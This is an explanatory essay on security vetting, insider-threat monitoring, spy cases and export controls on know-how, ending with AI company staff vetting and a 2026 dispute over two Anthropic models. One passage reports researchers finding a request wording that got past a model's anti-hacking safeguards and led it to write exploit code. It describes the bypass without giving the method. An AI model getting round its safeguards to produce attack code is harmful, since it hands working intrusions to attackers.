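President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all civilian federal employees in March 1947. Over the next six years officials checked more than 4.7 million people. Loyalty boards dismissed or rejected about 560 of them, and several thousand more resigned or withdrew while under investigation. Seth Richardson, who chaired the board that reviewed these cases, told senators in 1950 that the programme had not uncovered a single case of espionage. Soviet agents had worked in Washington, but they were exposed mainly by defectors and decrypted cables, and many had left the government before the boards started. The checks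 may have deterred other agents, but nobody can measure that.

Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff at the US Employment Service, lost her job because unnamed informants had said she was a communist. She denied it and brought witnesses. The loyalty board could not tell her who her accusers were because the FBI had withheld their names from its members. An appeals court upheld her dismissal in 1950. The Supreme Court divided four to four the next year, which left the ruling in place.

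Officials also drove out gay men and lesbians, in a purge that historians call the lavender scare. In February 1950 a State Department official told senators that the department had got rid of 91 homosexual employees. President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 of 1953 listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for considering someone a security risk. The historian David K. Johnson estimates that thousands of people lost their jobs. In 1957 the Army Map Service dismissed Frank Kameny, an astronomer with a Harvard doctorate, shortly before the government needed astronomers for its space programme.

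The official reason for excluding gay employees was that a foreign agent could blackmail them by threatening to expose them. When a Senate committee looked for examples in 1950, its main case was Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence chief who had spied for Russia before the First World War. Later American cases don't support the theory. Of the 148 spies Fischer studied, six were known to be homosexual and the orientation of 36 was unknown. Homosexuality was not known to have been a significant factor in any of the cases. The policy itself also gave blackmailers a threat to use, because exposure now meant dismissal. In 1995, President Clinton barred discrimination by sexual orientation in clearance decisions.

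### The Oppenheimer hearing

The most famous clearance case was Oppenheimer's. By 1953 he had little access left, as he was only an occasional consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the nuclear programme. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December.

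Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and early 1940s, and the Commission had known about nearly all of them when it cleared him in 1947. One newer charge was that he had opposed building the hydrogen bomb. The most damaging fact dated from 1943, when his friend Haakon Chevalier told him about a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but when he reported the approach months later, he lied to security officers about it, partly to protect Chevalier.

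A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case over four weeks in April and May 1954. The FBI tapped his conversations with his lawyers and sent reports to Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman and Oppenheimer's enemy. The Commission's counsel could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance to read. The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but recommended, two to one, against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed, four to one, on 29 June, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

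General Groves's testimony shows how much the clearance decision depended on the standard applied. He had ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in 1943, over the objections of his own security officers, because he thought the project could not do without him. In 1954 he still did not believe Oppenheimer would knowingly commit a disloyal act, but said he would not clear him under the standard in the postwar Atomic Energy Act. The facts had hardly changed since the war. Groves had weighed the risk against the loss to the project, while the board looked mainly at the risk.

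Historians working from notes on KGB files have since concluded that Soviet intelligence tried to recruit Oppenheimer and failed, yet the stricter screening of later years excluded him. Wartime screening had cleared Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both passed bomb secrets to the Soviets. Fuchs was vetted by the British, whose judgment the Americans accepted, and Hall by the Americans themselves. Three cases prove little about a system that judged many thousands of people, but they illustrate how visible political associations could attract more attention than actual spying.

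In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the 1954 decision on the ground that the Commission had broken its own rules. She did not decide whether he should have had a clearance. The case had deprived the government of one of its best-informed advisers and divided American physicists for a generation. Many of them never forgave Edward Teller for testifying against Oppenheimer. As with Qian Xuesen, the harm from removing him was more certain than the risk he had posed.

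### AI in the checks, and checks on AI staff

The vetting agencies now want AI to do part of the work. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports DCSA's claim that it has cut some steps from months to hours. An official there said the aim was for AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human. The agency is interested in AI because of its workload. Another official said in 2025 that it performed about 10,000 investigations a day, according to Air University, the US Air Force's education centre.

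AI could shorten the investigation considerably, since much of it consists of finding and comparing records. But contractors now wait longer for an adjudicator than for the investigation, and faster searches may lengthen that wait by producing more things to judge. Automated checks on people who already hold clearances have had this effect. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. A faster check also doesn't change the base rate. An AI system that found twice as many debts and foreign contacts would help only if those facts distinguished spies from everyone else better than they have so far.

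AI companies may soon get government help with hiring. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships within 120 days with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the help may include "assisting with personnel vetting". This could be valuable because a company can search public records but usually can't find out whether an applicant's old university friend works for a foreign intelligence service. The memorandum does not specify what checks the agencies would make, and it does not require AI staff to hold clearances.

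Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on a national security law site, proposes matching the check to the harm a person could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- People who use unreleased models, or test models for help with weapons or hacking, would also face questions about travel, money and continuing contacts abroad.
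- The few who could copy model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would get something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire, some of the SEAD-4 guidelines and continuing checks.

This produces fewer false positives than vetting everyone equally, and it focuses effort where one bad decision would do the most harm. It also takes less staff time than full clearances, which matters in a fast-moving industry. A contractor's wait for a Top Secret clearance is now longer than some estimates of the American lead over China in AI.

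The foreign-influence guideline will be hard to use in these companies. As of July 2023, roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad, according to figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited by Just Security. Most of the staff in such a group would have foreign relatives or friends, so a check for those ties would flag most of them. Just Security therefore recommends that officials look at what a person has done and whom they still deal with, and not treat nationality alone as a risk. Requiring a formal clearance would be much more restrictive, because normally only American citizens can hold one. The NSA's idea of requiring clearances for AI work on cryptography would exclude many of the people now doing that work. Foreign staff may also need export licences for some work, even if they pass vetting.

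Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, where state law limits how secretly a company can investigate someone. When an employer pays an outside firm to look into a person's background, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate.

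Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive jobs. Either change would protect intelligence sources and keep spies from learning what investigators knew about them. It would also put an innocent engineer in much the same position as Dorothy Bailey, because the employer would be acting on accusations that neither it nor the engineer had seen. A contractor's employee who is refused a clearance can read a statement of reasons and ask for a hearing. The proposal includes no equivalent for AI staff, although the government could offer one without naming its sources.

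## Watching people who already have access

Most of the American spies Herbig studied seem to have passed their vetting honestly and become spies later. Organisations that guard weapons or secrets therefore keep watching people after giving them access. They rely mainly on five controls.

| Control | Signal | Who acts on it | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | A second authorised person sees the act or must agree to it | The second person, on the spot | The two collude, or someone threatens both |
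| Personnel Reliability Program | Colleagues' reports, medical records, drug tests | The commander, or an official the commander appoints | Colleagues keep quiet and staff hide illness |
| Access logs | Records of doors opened, files read and searches made | Security staff who review them | Nobody reads them, or the insider runs the system |
| Financial disclosure | Employees' own statements of income, property and debts | Investigators | People lie or have a plausible story |
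| Continuous vetting | Automatic alerts from police, credit and other records | An analyst, then an adjudicator | The spy has done nothing that reaches a database |

### The two-person rule

The officers who launch American land-based nuclear missiles work in pairs. Both must turn keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The military also bars anyone from entering certain zones around the weapons alone. The second person has to understand the task, because someone who can't tell maintenance from tampering adds little protection.

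In theory, the rule is extremely strong. If one cleared person in 12,000 is a spy, which is the higher of the rates calculated for clearance holders, and an employer pairs people at random, only one pair in 144 million would be two spies.

Accomplices don't meet at random, though. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database of crimes at guarded sites, about 10 per cent of which were conspiracies among insiders. They also describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault would open only if two managers worked together, so the thieves took two managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors charged one of the managers as a willing accomplice, but a court acquitted him.

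The rule also occupies a second person for as long as the task lasts. That is practical for arming a weapon, but it takes a great deal of staff time when the task is reading documents, which is how most secrets leak.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. Clearance decisions mainly assess loyalty and honesty, but this programme also checks whether a person is currently fit to do the job. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes two levels of post: "controlled", which requires a Secret clearance, and "critical", which requires a Top Secret clearance. Everyone selected is subject to drug testing, and people in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraphs.

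A certifying official, usually the commander, first reviews the person's record and health. After that, supervisors and fellow workers must report changes such as heavy drinking or erratic behaviour, and medical staff must report any treatment that could affect judgment or alertness. The official can suspend someone from nuclear work immediately while looking into a report, then restore or remove them. The Department of Energy runs a similar scheme for its nuclear staff, the Human Reliability Program, in which supervisors and doctors assess each person every year.

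Removals are common. In 1975 the military removed about 5,000 of some 120,000 people, or 4 per cent. The yearly rate reached about 5 per cent in 1978 and fell to about 3 per cent by the late 1980s. Drug abuse was the most frequent reason in the early years, so the wider drug testing that began in the early 1980s may explain part of the fall.

These rates are hundreds of times higher than even the pessimistic estimate for spying. Drinking and drug use are common enough that reports of them will often be right, which gives the programme an advantage over a search for spies. But nobody knows how many of the people removed would have done harm.

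The programme also misses people who show obvious signs of trouble. Abrams reports that 1,024 certified people were responsible for 1,700 nuclear weapons at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. In January 1989 a teenage Marine guard there shot himself on duty. He had talked about suicide for weeks but was still certified.

Colleagues often have good reasons to say nothing. Bunn and Sagan examine the case of Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years. Removing him would have required a long and tiresome procedure, and his superiors at the Walter Reed hospital knew that he would soon transfer to another base. The Army kept detailed notes on officers only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved on. Hasan arrived in Texas with only positive evaluations, which soldiers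 call being "packaged for export".

### Ames and the unexplained money

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked against Soviet intelligence, began selling the names of American agents to the KGB in April 1985. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten of those agents. Ames received about $2.5 million, and in 1989, when his salary was less than $70,000, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. He explained his wealth by saying that his Colombian wife came from a rich family.

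That November a colleague who knew Ames's wife reported that the story of her family's wealth was implausible. A CIA investigator searched Treasury records and found three large cash transactions. He then left for a training course, and nobody took over the case. A source in Bogotá later told the CIA that the family was wealthy. Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991.

In 1992, the CIA officer Sandra Grimes made the breakthrough in the Aldrich Ames case by comparing the dates of his bank deposits with the dates of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat. Large deposits had followed the lunches. Neither list proved much alone, since meeting Soviet officials was part of his job and the money might have come from his wife. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

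President Clinton responded to the Ames case in 1995 with an order that made people in the most sensitive posts file financial statements and let investigators see their bank and travel records. Ames could have repeated on the form his story that the money came from his wife's family, but an investigator could have asked for his bank records years earlier. The order would have done little against Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba out of conviction and took almost no money.

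Continuous vetting automates part of this work. Investigators used to re-examine people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances every ten. Computers now check criminal, credit, travel and other records continuously. When a check finds something, an analyst confirms that it matters and is about the right person, then passes it on for investigation or a decision. The agency can now learn of an arrest within days, when before it might not have found out for years.

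It is less clear that the system would have caught Ames sooner, because the CIA already had the Treasury records in 1990 but lacked somebody to finish the inquiry. More alerts can make that problem worse, as the growing queue at the American vetting agencies suggests. Bunn and Sagan give an extreme example from Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium. A new detection system there produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards grew tired of checking them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and hammered on the wall of the storage building before anyone came.

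### Hanssen, Snowden and the logs

Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001 while working in counterintelligence at the FBI. He searched the bureau's case database for his own name, to learn whether he was under suspicion, and for the places where he left packages for his handlers. The system logged these searches, but nobody reviewed the logs. Few innocent employees would search for all of these things, so the searches were about as strong a sign of spying as a log can contain.

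Hanssen's knowledge of the FBI protected him in other ways. Bunn and Sagan note that he avoided transfers that would have required a polygraph and changed how he contacted the Russians whenever he felt close to being caught. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor in 1990 about unexplained cash, but the supervisor did nothing. The FBI finally identified Hanssen by paying a former KGB officer for a file that included a recording of his voice.

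In 2013 Edward Snowden was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, where he had worked as a system administrator. System administrators keep computers running and can therefore open or move other people's files, so large-scale copying looked like part of the work. Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2005) had already advised employers to log what staff do online and to take extra care with administrators. The NSA had software for spotting unusual activity but had not yet installed it at the Hawaii site.

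Afterwards the NSA announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number by 90 per cent. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not fully carried out either measure.

People disagree about whether Snowden's case was only a failure of security. He gave the documents to journalists to expose surveillance he thought was unlawful, and in 2020 a federal appeals court held that one of the programmes he revealed, the bulk collection of telephone records, had been illegal. Better monitoring would have stopped that disclosure as well as the many others that had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

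Ten years after Snowden's leaks, an Air National Guard computer specialist named Jack Teixeira posted secret documents in an online chat group. His supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need and told him to stop, but they let him keep his access.

### Ivins and a case without a trial

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people fell ill, and five died. The Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. Bunn and Sagan accept that Ivins probably did it. They think he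 wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in a vaccine he had helped develop, and that he did not intend to kill anyone.

His mental health should have raised concern whether or not he was guilty. In 2000 he described paranoid thoughts in emails to a colleague and told a counsellor about a plan to poison someone. A group of psychiatrists later reviewed his records and concluded that the records should have disqualified him from working with anthrax, and that the Army could have seen them before 2001 if it had asked. But the government had already named him as the killer when the psychiatrists did their review, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they would have at the time.

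The laboratory's door records also showed that Ivins had spent unusually long periods alone there at night in the weeks before the letters went out. The FBI treated this as evidence against him, but some of his colleagues thought it proved little, since scientists often work late. A rule against working alone with anthrax would have made secret work much harder for him or anyone else in the building.

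### Bunn and Sagan's ten lessons

Bunn and Sagan collected examples of failures from banks, bodyguards, spy agencies and nuclear sites, and drew ten lessons for nuclear managers, each about a reassuring assumption they should avoid.

| The assumption | How it fared in these cases |
|---|---|
| Serious insiders exist only in other organisations | The FBI looked for Hanssen's crimes at the CIA |
| Background checks solve the problem | All four men had passed them |
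| Someone will act on obvious warning signs | False for Ames, Hanssen and Ivins |
| Insiders don't conspire | No test, since all four apparently acted without an accomplice inside |
| One strong protection is enough | Ames's polygraphs reassured the CIA wrongly |
| Workplace culture and grievances don't matter | Unclear, since many unhappy colleagues did no harm |
| Insiders can't work around the safeguards | False for Hanssen and Snowden |
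| Staff follow the security rules | Mixed, since the main gaps were in the rules and in checking |
| Only malicious insiders do damage | False for Snowden by his own account, and for Ivins if Bunn and Sagan are right |
| Prevention is enough, with no plan for limiting damage | The NSA could not establish exactly what Snowden had taken |

The warning about safeguards is the most relevant. Bunn saw another example at a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s, where staff leaving the vault had to walk through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. Radiation from a neighbouring building set off the American detector on Thursdays. The guards switched that detector off every Thursday, so every employee knew when a theft was less likely to be detected.

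The evidence for the lesson about warning signs is weaker than it seems. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 97 per cent had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand and 92 per cent had recently suffered a setback at work. The study looked only at saboteurs, so it doesn't show how common these signs are among people who did nothing wrong. Fischer's figures on drug and alcohol abuse among spies have the same limitation.

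Nearly all the failures in the guide also came from too little suspicion. Bunn and Sagan do mention Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors accused him of stealing weapons designs for China, and a judge later apologised to him. But none of the ten lessons covers the risk of suspecting an innocent person.

### Mole hunts and hidden illness

The CIA made that mistake under James Angleton, its head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974. Angleton had trusted Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who turned out to be a Soviet agent. In the early 1960s a KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, persuaded Angleton that Moscow also had a spy inside the CIA, though his clues were thin, one being that the spy's name began with K.

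Angleton's staff went through the files for officers who matched Golitsyn's description. The search damaged the careers of several loyal people, including Peter Karlow, whom the CIA forced out in 1963, and found no Soviet agent among the agency's own officers. Work against the Soviet Union nearly stopped, because any Russian who offered to help might have been sent by the KGB. The CIA held the defector Yuri Nosenko in solitary confinement for about three years because officers who believed Golitsyn thought Nosenko was a fake. In 1980 Congress passed a law that let the agency compensate officers harmed by the hunt.

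Angleton's excessive suspicion continued to damage the CIA after he left. Officers reacted by becoming reluctant to suspect one another, and many accounts give this as one reason the agency took almost nine years to catch Ames.

Investigators of real crimes have also suspected the wrong person. While Hanssen was still spying, the FBI became convinced that the culprit was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, and the CIA kept him away from work for well over a year. The FBI's first main suspect for the anthrax letters was Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick, and the government later settled with him for about $5.8 million.

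Medical monitoring can also discourage people from seeing doctors. If a diagnosis can end a career, they may avoid getting one, and then neither they nor their employer learns about the illness. Good figures for nuclear staff are hard to find, but airline pilots face a similar choice because they need a medical certificate to fly. William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 pilots for a paper published in 2022, and 56 per cent said they had avoided or limited health care for fear of losing the certificate. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden his illness from the airline flew an airliner into a mountain, killing everyone on board. A reliability programme can reduce this problem by keeping suspensions short and making return to work routine, so that people risk less by asking for help.

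### How AI companies watch their staff

AI companies now hire people who did this work for governments. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own employees. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The companies also restrict movement within their buildings. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces", and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

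Anthropic told investors that people using false identities keep applying for its jobs, and that foreign states or competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Vetting can help catch false identities, but no background check can stop someone from pressuring existing staff, as happened at Northern Bank. The companies publish little about what their monitoring flags or how often it is wrong.

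Google's badge records made it seem that Linwei Ding, one of its engineers, was at work when he was abroad, because a colleague had scanned his badge at the office. The Justice Department charged Ding in March 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. According to the indictment, he moved confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

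On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it had come from. It then put a camera in the room, which filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television. The company fired him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data.

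Other cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to be in it. He had also used a software tool to ask about the company's meeting rooms and their calendars. As with Hanssen's searches, the records existed before anyone had a reason to look at them, and they seem to have become suspicious only after the recorder was found. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who want AI companies to limit more tightly what employees can access. Stricter permissions alone would not have stopped Alfozan, who already lacked permission to enter the room, but a lock that enforced the permission might have.

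His purpose in making the recordings is still in dispute. Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings, some with AI-made transcripts sorted by date and content, and messages to a member of the Saudi royal family about AI projects in the kingdom, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). His lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent, as Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not finished. A judge released him on a $1 million bond in late November, and on 3 December the government asked the court to jail him again, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

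## Export controls on what people know

Clearances and monitoring apply to people an organisation has trusted with its secrets. But much of what a rival state wants to learn is not classified, and American law protects some of it by treating the act of teaching it to a foreigner as an export. If an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled manufacturing process to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to China.

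### When teaching counts as an export

Two sets of rules control the export of knowledge. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other military equipment. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mostly cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips and precise machine tools.

| | Arms rules (ITAR) | Dual-use rules (EAR) |
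|---|---|---|
| Who runs them | State Department | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) |
| Knowledge covered | "Technical data" about listed weapons | "Technology" and source code for listed items |
| Does expert help count as an export? | Yes, as a "defence service" | Generally only if it releases controlled technology |
| Which country a foreign person stands for | Every country where they hold or have held citizenship, or hold permanent residency | Their most recent citizenship or permanent residency |

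Technical data is the information someone needs to design, build, repair or use a weapon. A defence service is help with any of those things, including training. The National Law Review gives the example of a device for steering military drones. The technology behind it is technical data, and telling someone how to use it is a defence service. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, providing a defence service to a foreign person is an export wherever it happens. An American consultant who flies to France and advises a missile maker from memory therefore needs permission, even though no document has crossed a border.

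The dual-use rules rely on the idea of a deemed export, which BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines as releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. A conversation can be a release, and so can showing people a machine if they can work out the technology by looking at it. The rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, because it reveals little about how the program works.

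An earlier version of the regulation, *15 CFR § 734.2* (2014), also counted the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" as a release. Under that wording, an engineer who went home and used what she had learned could have been exporting it. BIS dropped the phrase when it rewrote its definitions in 2016.

The main exemption is for research that scientists intend to publish. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* define fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. Without this exemption, American universities could hardly teach foreign graduate students in some fields. The exemption depends on whether researchers plan to publish, not on how dangerous the result is, so the same experiment can be free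 of controls at a university and need a licence at a company. An AI company that keeps its methods secret cannot use the exemption, although its foreign staff need a licence only if the technology is controlled for their country.

### One engineer's licence

Suppose a chip company in Oregon wants to hire a Chinese citizen who has just finished an American doctorate to develop a controlled type of processor. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains that the company must first certify, on her visa petition, whether it needs a licence. It needs one to show her the technology if it would need one to send the technology to China. If she had since become a British citizen, the company would look up the rule for Britain instead, and if she had a green card, it would not need a licence.

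BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) describe how a company applies for a license. Each application covers one person and must state a dollar value for the export, though BIS accepts $1. The company uploads the person's passport, visa and work permit, along with a CV that lists her education, jobs, publications and military service and explains any gaps. A letter describes the technology, the address where she will see it, what she will do with it and how she will work with colleagues who use it.

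The company must also submit a technology control plan, which sets out in writing which staff may access export-controlled information and how the company checks this. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and regular self-evaluation. A plan might give the engineer a badge that opens her own laboratory but not the one next door, and a login that hides other projects' files. Like Groves's compartmentalisation, this restricts each person's access to information, but here the restrictions depend partly on citizenship.

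BIS's policy is to approve the licence if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong users and the company accepts the conditions. The engineer signs a promise not to pass the technology on without permission. Every year the company reports on her visa and her job. If she leaves, the company must report that and, if it knows, why she left and where she went. These requirements end when she gets a green card, although that changes neither her knowledge nor her loyalties.

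Export licences of all kinds took an average of 62 days to process in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), which draws on BIS's reports. Contractors wait about four times as long for a Top Secret clearance.

The licence mainly controls what an employee can learn, and does little to control what she does with it afterwards. BIS justifies the requirement on the grounds that nothing discloses know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. Collins found much the same about lasers. But once she has the skill, only her signed promise and the fear of prosecution keep her from taking it to another employer abroad. In 2024 the Commerce Department's inspector general examined 76 of 17,801 approved applications for exports to China and found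 that all 76 followed the regulations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China report says*). The review tested whether officials had followed their own procedures, so it could not show where the technology went later.

### Professor Roth's students

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison largely for sharing data with his own research students. He was a consultant to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small Knoxville company with an Air Force contract. The company was developing plasma actuators, which steer a drone with electrically charged air instead of moving flaps.

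Roth proposed two graduate students for the work, one American and one Chinese. According to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Roth*, the Chinese student, Xin Dai, at first had no access to the project's controlled data but later received the weekly reports. An Iranian student could also use the test equipment. In May 2006 Roth flew to China with project data. According to *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, from the Air Force's criminal investigators (OSI), Roth once asked Dai to email controlled material to a Chinese professor Roth was visiting.

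The exemption for fundamental research did not help Roth. The Air Force had paid for applied research towards a specific military need, and such work is subject to export controls, according to UMass Medical School's training slides on the case. On appeal, Roth argued that he had not known the law and had not meant to break it, Courthouse News reported. The Sixth Circuit held in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011) that prosecutors needed to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the devices were on the official list of weapons. A university export officer had warned him before the trip. He was 72 when the judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

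Prosecutors did not have to show that China or Iran had gained anything, so we can learn little from the case about how much harm the rule prevents. Professors took notice because Roth had given everyone in his group the same reports, as supervisors normally do.

### Americans in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the United States restricted American expertise directly. BIS had just banned the sale of advanced chipmaking tools to China, but Chinese plants could still get foreign tools that American law did not reach. Under the new rule, "US persons" needed a licence to deliver or service equipment, or otherwise support production, at Chinese plants making advanced chips, such as processors of roughly the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. US persons include American citizens and green-card holders wherever they live, so the rule applied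 to a naturalised American who had worked in Shanghai for ten years.

Within days of the new controls, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. American toolmakers pulled engineers out of the memory-chip company YMTC. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who had to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

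A year later BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries. The rule now applies mainly to Americans employed by Chinese firms.

It is much harder to say what the rule slowed. In September 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre processor, well past the rule's 14-nanometre limit, made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. But TechInsights had found a simpler 7-nanometre SMIC chip three months before the rule existed, so SMIC already had much of the skill. YMTC kept selling memory with more than 200 layers, and by early 2025 CXMT, another Chinese company, was selling working memory that also appeared to be past the American limit. The departure of American staff did not stop these companies.

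Losing help from the toolmakers' engineers may still have delayed Chinese companies and raised their expenses, since those engineers usually make the skilled adjustments that new tools need. Nobody can separate these effects from those of the tool ban in the same regulation, the controls that Japan and the Netherlands added in 2023, and the Chinese companies' stockpiling of machines.

People whom the rule does not cover have also brought their skills to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of machine, with help from former ASML engineers, some of them Chinese-born and recently retired. The laboratory gave at least one recruit an identity card in a false name. The prototype could produce the extreme ultraviolet light it needed but had not yet made a working chip.

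BIS's October 2022 controls stopped Americans from helping an advanced plant in Wuhan but, oddly, exempted deemed exports of the newly controlled technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that American companies could therefore release it to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. American chip companies depend heavily on Chinese engineers, and requiring a licence for each of them would have hurt the industry the controls were meant to protect.

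### The June 2026 letter

Anthropic released two versions of one AI model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of wording requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

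On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to let any foreign person use either model. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

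The two sides disagree about what led to this. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official also said the models should stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same attack code.

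More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic that first weekend. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

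If Anthropic is right about the other models, the order kept very little from foreign hackers, who could have used Kimi. The official described a more sensible aim, to give defenders a few more weeks. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it for defence.

### From an expert to a model

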